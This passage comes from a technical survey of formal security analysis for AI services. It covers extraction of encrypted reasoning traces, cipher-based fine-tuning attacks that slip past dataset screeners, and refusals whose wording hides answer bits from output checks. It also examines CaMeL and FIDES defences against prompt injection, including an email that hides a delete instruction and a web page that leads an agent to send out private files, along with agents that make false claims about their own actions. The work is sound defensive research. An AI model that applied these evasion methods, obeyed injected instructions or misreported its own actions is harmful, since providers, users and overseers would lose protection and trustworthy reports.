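The term *r*[*u*, *c*, *m*, *q*] stands for the trace that model *m* writes about question *q* in that session. Naming traces this way lets a few rules cover an unlimited number of them. The term block(*a*, *x*) is the trace *x* encrypted under the provider's key, with associated data *a*. No rule lets the attacker open, alter or make a block, which amounts to assuming perfect encryption.

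Suppose that the associated data contains only a version number, *v*. Three rules describe what the attacker can do:

$$\text{Ask:}\quad \mathrm{owns}(u),\ \mathrm{knows}(q) \;\to\; \mathrm{knows}(\mathrm{block}(v,\ r[u,c,m,q]))$$

$$\text{Resume:}\quad \mathrm{owns}(u),\ \mathrm{knows}(\mathrm{block}(v,x)) \;\to\; \mathrm{context}(u,c,m,x)$$

$$\text{Repeat:}\quad \mathrm{owns}(u),\ \mathrm{context}(u,c,m,x) \;\to\; \mathrm{knows}(x)$$

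The attacker chooses the session and the model each time. "Repeat" is the cautious assumption that anyone who can query a model can learn anything in its context. Real models often refuse, but an attacker can rephrase the request and try again.

An attacker with account *a* can now derive the strong model's reasoning:

| Step | Rule | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | The attacker owns *a* and knows *q* |
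| 1 | Ask the strong model in session 1 | The attacker has block(*v*, *r*[*a*, 1, strong, *q*]) |
| 2 | Resume with the weak model in session 2 | The weak model can read the trace |
| 3 | Repeat | The attacker knows the trace |

Step 2 works because nothing in *v* records which model wrote the trace. The repair is to put the account, session and model into the associated data and to require all three to match:

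$$\text{Ask:}\quad \mathrm{owns}(u),\ \mathrm{knows}(q) \;\to\; \mathrm{knows}(\mathrm{block}((u,c,m),\ r[u,c,m,q]))$$

$$\text{Resume:}\quad \mathrm{owns}(u),\ \mathrm{knows}(\mathrm{block}((u,c,m),x)) \;\to\; \mathrm{context}(u,c,m,x)$$

The attacker can no longer give the block to the weak model, so this derivation stops at step 2. But the attacker can resume session 1 with the strong model, and "Repeat" then yields the same trace. The effect of each binding depends on whose trace the attacker wants and which model reads it out:

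| Route to the trace | No binding | User | User and session | User, session and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's trace, through any model | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| The attacker's own session with the strong model, through the weak model | Open | Open | Open | Closed |
| The same session, through the strong model itself | Open | Open | Open | Open |

Binding to the user gives the strongest result. It protects a stranger's trace however models behave, even if every model repeats whatever it reads, because the attacker cannot get the trace into a conversation they control. The guarantee assumes sound encryption and a login that the attacker cannot bypass.

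The last route stays open under every binding. Closing it in the formal model requires exempting the strong model from "Repeat", which amounts to assuming that the strong model always refuses, and no derivation can establish that. Panfilov and colleagues leave it to training to close this gap, and a provider can only measure how often the model fails to refuse, as OpenAI did.

The formal model is still useful because it shows which refusals matter. According to the compatibility tests of July 2026, a trace from Claude Opus 4.8 stayed secret only if all six of the Claude models tested refused to transcribe it. For a trace from GPT-5.6 Sol, three models had to refuse. With full binding, only the model that wrote the trace has to refuse, so the provider can concentrate its training and filters on that model.

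Binding to the session closes none of these routes on its own. An invented conversation can make a model easier to persuade, but "Repeat" already assumes that persuasion succeeds, so the rules cannot represent this benefit. Session binding does help with a different requirement, that a model should treat text as its own earlier reasoning only if it wrote that text in the same session:

$$\mathrm{context}(u,c,m,x) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{wrote}(u,c,m,x)$$

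Without binding, an attacker can violate this property by inserting a block from another conversation. Full binding prevents that, although a malicious web page in the same session could still steer the reasoning before the provider encrypts it. The rules also don't represent the order of blocks, which the hash chain proposed by Panfilov and colleagues is meant to protect. Because terms have no length, the model would not capture Green's attack, which used the size of a trace to learn secrets.

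### Logits, distillation, fine-tuning and combined requests

Logits suit formal analysis well, and linear algebra is the right tool for it. Before releasing an interface, a designer can use it to prove what an attacker could recover of the last layer and what would remain ambiguous after any number of queries. Earlier layers also affect the logits but are harder to analyze, and the failure of known attacks on them does not prove that they are safe.

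A shared prompt cache can also be held to an exact rule, non-interference, which requires that one customer's prompts have no effect on what another customer observes, including response times. Separate caches remove the direct violation, but customers who share processors could still slow one another down.

Distillation makes security hard to define for a model's interface. Non-interference for the weights would require the interface to give the same answers whatever the weights are, which would make the service useless. A cryptographer might instead require that the interface reveal no more than the model's answers do. An interface could fully meet this requirement and still allow distillation, because a student model can be trained on the answers alone.

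A more useful theorem would give the number of answers a student model needs to reach a given level of skill. No accepted theory provides that number for language models, and it would depend on the questions, the student model and its prior training. Query monitoring cannot in general make up for the lack of such a theory, because covert queries can look like legitimate ones.

Fine-tuning is hard to model formally because, although a training job is a definite calculation, nobody knows how to turn a dataset into a statement of everything the new model will do. Importing a key into an HSM is easier to model because its effect can be stated in one line, which says that the device now holds this key with these permissions. The effect of a training job also depends on earlier jobs. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes a two-phase attack in which the first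 job teaches the model a code using only harmless text, and the second trains it on harmful material written in that code. A screener who sees only the second file may find nothing wrong with it.

Checking outputs has a similar weakness. The same paper discusses a method by Davies and colleagues in which a fine-tuned model always refuses but chooses between two wordings of the refusal. Each reply is harmless by itself, but the choice of wording reveals one bit of the answer. The paper's probes were not trained to detect this method.

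The paper formalises the defence problem as a constrained optimisation, in which the provider tries to detect as many harmful prompts or datasets as possible while keeping the service useful to honest customers. This is precise enough to compare defences by their detection rates, but it isn't a security proof and doesn't rule out attacks that the benchmark lacks.

A formal tool could check the steps around a training job, such as whether a customer can query a checkpoint before it passes evaluation. It could also find dangerous interactions between features. For example, if a provider let a tuned model read its base model's encrypted reasoning, a customer could train the tuned model to repeat whatever it reads. The cautious assumption that a model reveals everything it reads would then be true. The provider could prevent this by binding each encrypted reasoning block to the model that produced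 it and treating each tuned model as a separate model. The customer could still train the tuned model to reveal its own reasoning.

Symbolic analysis fails for combined requests because they have no clearly defined target. The tool must be given a secret to check and a complete list of the ways an attacker can combine what they know. For a salary database, the secret is one number and the combining rule is subtraction. For a cyberattack, the rules would have to include textbooks, other AI models and the attacker's own skill. Experts could also disagree about whether explaining a software flaw helps attackers or defenders more. A forbidden action, such as sending a private file to a stranger, is much easier to specify.

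### Treating the model as untrusted

A developer can avoid having to predict the model's behavior by assuming that an attacker may control the model completely, the same assumption made about an application that calls a hardware security module. The proof then covers only the software that decides what the model may read and what effects its output can have.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this idea to agents that use tools. Its purpose is to stop prompt injections. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the system works as follows:

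1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. It cannot call tools or send instructions to the planner.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and the people allowed to read it.
4. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy.

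Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in an email. An instruction hidden in the email to delete the inbox has no effect, because the planner finished the program without reading the email. The attacker can still change the account number that the quarantined model extracts, but the number's tag shows that it came from an outside source, so the policy can block the payment.

The policy also blocks honest payments of this kind. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public test of agents under prompt injection. They ran 16 tasks three times each and compared CaMeL with Randori, an agent of their own:

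| System | Runs completed with GPT-5.2, of 48 | Runs completed with MiMo-v2.5, of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 32 | 34 |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 18 | 18 |
| Randori, with checks always on | 36 | 31 |

CaMeL therefore completed 14 fewer runs with one model and 16 fewer with the other when the checks were on. The exact loss is uncertain, because the test has only 16 different tasks and the researchers were comparing a rival with their own system. They cite a similar result from another group, whose own agent completed 15 of 21 office-messaging tasks without enforcing its policies and 8 when it enforced them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

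The security benefit of the checks looks small on this test. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them. Most of the protection comes from writing the plan before reading anything untrusted. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that the honest plan would never include. The checks matter more against an attacker who studies the plan and changes only the data it uses.

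Randori recovers many of the lost tasks through endorsement, a statement in the program that allows the program to use a particular untrusted value for a sensitive action. The planner writes this statement before it sees any outside data. With MiMo-v2.5, Randori completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without it.

Endorsement also explains Randori's only failures, which occurred in 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file with a false bill. The agent did what the user asked, using data the user had told it to trust. Tracking where the data came from cannot distinguish the false bill from a genuine one, so the policy can only allow both or block both.

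### What these systems prove

Verifying the surrounding software is ordinary program verification, but still easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues found two ways for secrets to escape CaMeL's tracking. In a simplified version of one, a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a secret condition causes it to change. If the balance is high, "rich" doesn't change, so it remains public even though its value reveals that the balance is high.

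The other leak uses CaMeL's retry loop, which runs outside the tracked program. A secret can determine whether the policy blocks an attempt, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret. An attacker who can trigger repeated attempts could recover all of it.

To rule out such leaks, Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved that it has a form of non-interference, meaning that changing a secret cannot change the probabilities of the public results, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof covers programs that the language model writes during the run. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified this one.

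The theorem applies to the same interpreter that calls the language model, which removes a common gap between the formal model and the deployed code. It still assumes that the tools label their data correctly and that the language model's replies follow fixed probabilities that depend only on the conversation. A provider would break the second assumption if it let other customers' private data influence those replies.

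Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee than full non-interference for their system, FIDES. It prevents an agent from passing secret data directly to an outsider, but an outsider may still infer something about that data from which tools the agent calls. Full non-interference would essentially forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret, which would make most office tasks impossible.

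FIDES also limits how much untrusted text can influence the agent. A quarantined model can read a long email and return only yes or no, so the email contributes at most one bit to the next decision. A policy may let some actions depend on a yes-or-no answer but not on free text. The limit would weaken if the agent could ask unlimited questions of this kind, since ten answers can carry ten bits.

On AgentDojo, FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were on. With the same policies enforced on both agents, it completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 percent more with OpenAI's o1. With the policies off, its extra mechanisms lowered performance by 6.3 percent relative to the basic agent. Better design can therefore reduce the number of tasks lost to a policy, though some tasks require data flows that the policy forbids.

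Asking the user for approval is another way to complete those tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) reports that a basic agent needed 1.5 to 2.6 times as many human approvals as agents that track information and enforce policies on it, while completing the same share of tasks. The result assumes that people notice and reject harmful actions, which is less likely if they approve requests out of habit.

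These designs also use more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task. The increase can be much larger for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In a test of 17 computer-use tasks, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) recorded about 13,000 output tokens without a defence and 456,000 with CaMeL.

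The protection may also disappear when developers adapt a design to a different kind of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL and Progent, another system for restricting an agent's privileges, to control agents at the level of shell commands. Across five models, nine of ten comparisons showed no clear change in the rate of successful attacks. Its version of Progent also reduced task completion by 64 to 75 percent on three of the four models where this was measured. The paper limits these conclusions to its own adaptations. One possible explanation is that a single shell command can do many different things, so a rule about commands restricts an agent's actions less precisely than a rule about payments or emails.

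The main limitation for a provider is that CaMeL and FIDES trust the user and distrust outside data, whereas in distillation or harmful fine-tuning the user is the attacker. Their approach can still help a provider enforce account boundaries, protect other customers' data and keep secrets out of a model's context. It cannot hide knowledge in the weights that the model may state in a reply, because no permission check can separate that knowledge from the service being sold.

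### Formal models of agent protocols

Researchers have begun to model the protocols through which agents use tools, delegate work and make payments. In December 2025, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) described formal verification of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, as "largely open", but several formal studies appeared in 2026.

Payments fit the older methods especially well, because a payment has definite terms. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, modelled four protocols in Tamarin. The attacker can intercept, change and replay messages, and the agent itself may alter an order or repeat a request. The researchers don't ask why the agent misbehaves, so the analysis doesn't need a theory of language models. Many of their security properties have this form:

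$$\forall \gamma, i.\ \mathrm{Effect}(\gamma)@i \;\Rightarrow\; \exists j<i.\ \mathrm{Requirement}(\gamma)@j$$

Here *γ* stands for details such as the payer, the price and the item, while *i* and *j* are points in time. For example, if a shop delivers a file, someone must already have paid for that same file. A protocol that checks the payment but not which file it was for has a missing binding, like the one in encrypted reasoning, and could let an attacker buy a cheap file and receive an expensive one.

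Of the 86 cases the study examined, 46 reproduced known problems or served to calibrate the method, and 40 were previously undocumented inconsistencies. For each violation they retained, the researchers added the missing condition and rechecked the model. They tested the new findings for one protocol, x402, on three implementations, and confirmed ten representative findings across the protocols with running code or other evidence. An inconsistency in a specification doesn't always mean that a deployed service is vulnerable, because the service's developers may have added a check that the specification omits.

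*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures that appear when protocols work together. In its main example, an agent has one tool that fetches web pages and another that reads local files. A malicious page contains instructions to read a private file and then send it out through the web tool. Each call is valid, and checking either tool alone would miss the attack. An analysis tool can search for this harm because it is a definite event, unlike harm assembled from permitted answers.

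Researchers described five protocols in TLA+, a language for specifying a system's states and the steps between them. Of 55 combinations of a protocol and a security check, 35 revealed a problem in the specification, and implementation tests confirmed 12 of these. The researchers then modelled eight pairings of protocols, which failed 30 of 43 security requirements.

The researchers added many of the requirements themselves because the specifications assigned the responsibility to nobody, so the 30 failures can't all be counted as breaches of the protocols' own rules. Their search stopped after 12 operations, so a requirement that passed could still fail in a longer sequence. They found one clear breach of a written rule. The MCP specification says that servers must sanitise what their tools return, but the reference software did no sanitising, so a proof based on the specification alone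 would have assumed a protection that didn't exist.

Other work deals with agents that report to one another. *A2ABreak* (2026) analyses the specification of A2A, a protocol for delegating work between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines prompt injections that cross from one agent to another. *PCM* (2026) proposes that an agent's claim should count as proven only if another party's records support it. If an agent says that it connected to a server but the records show only an attempt, the claim remains unproven. In the paper's benchmark, models of six deployed protocols accepted between 70.8 and 100 percent of the false claims. Under *PCM*, a compromised agent can still lie, and it can still request anything its permissions allow.

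None of these formal models covers fine-tuning, log probabilities or encrypted reasoning, because they describe what an agent that already has access to a finished model can do with its tools and permissions.
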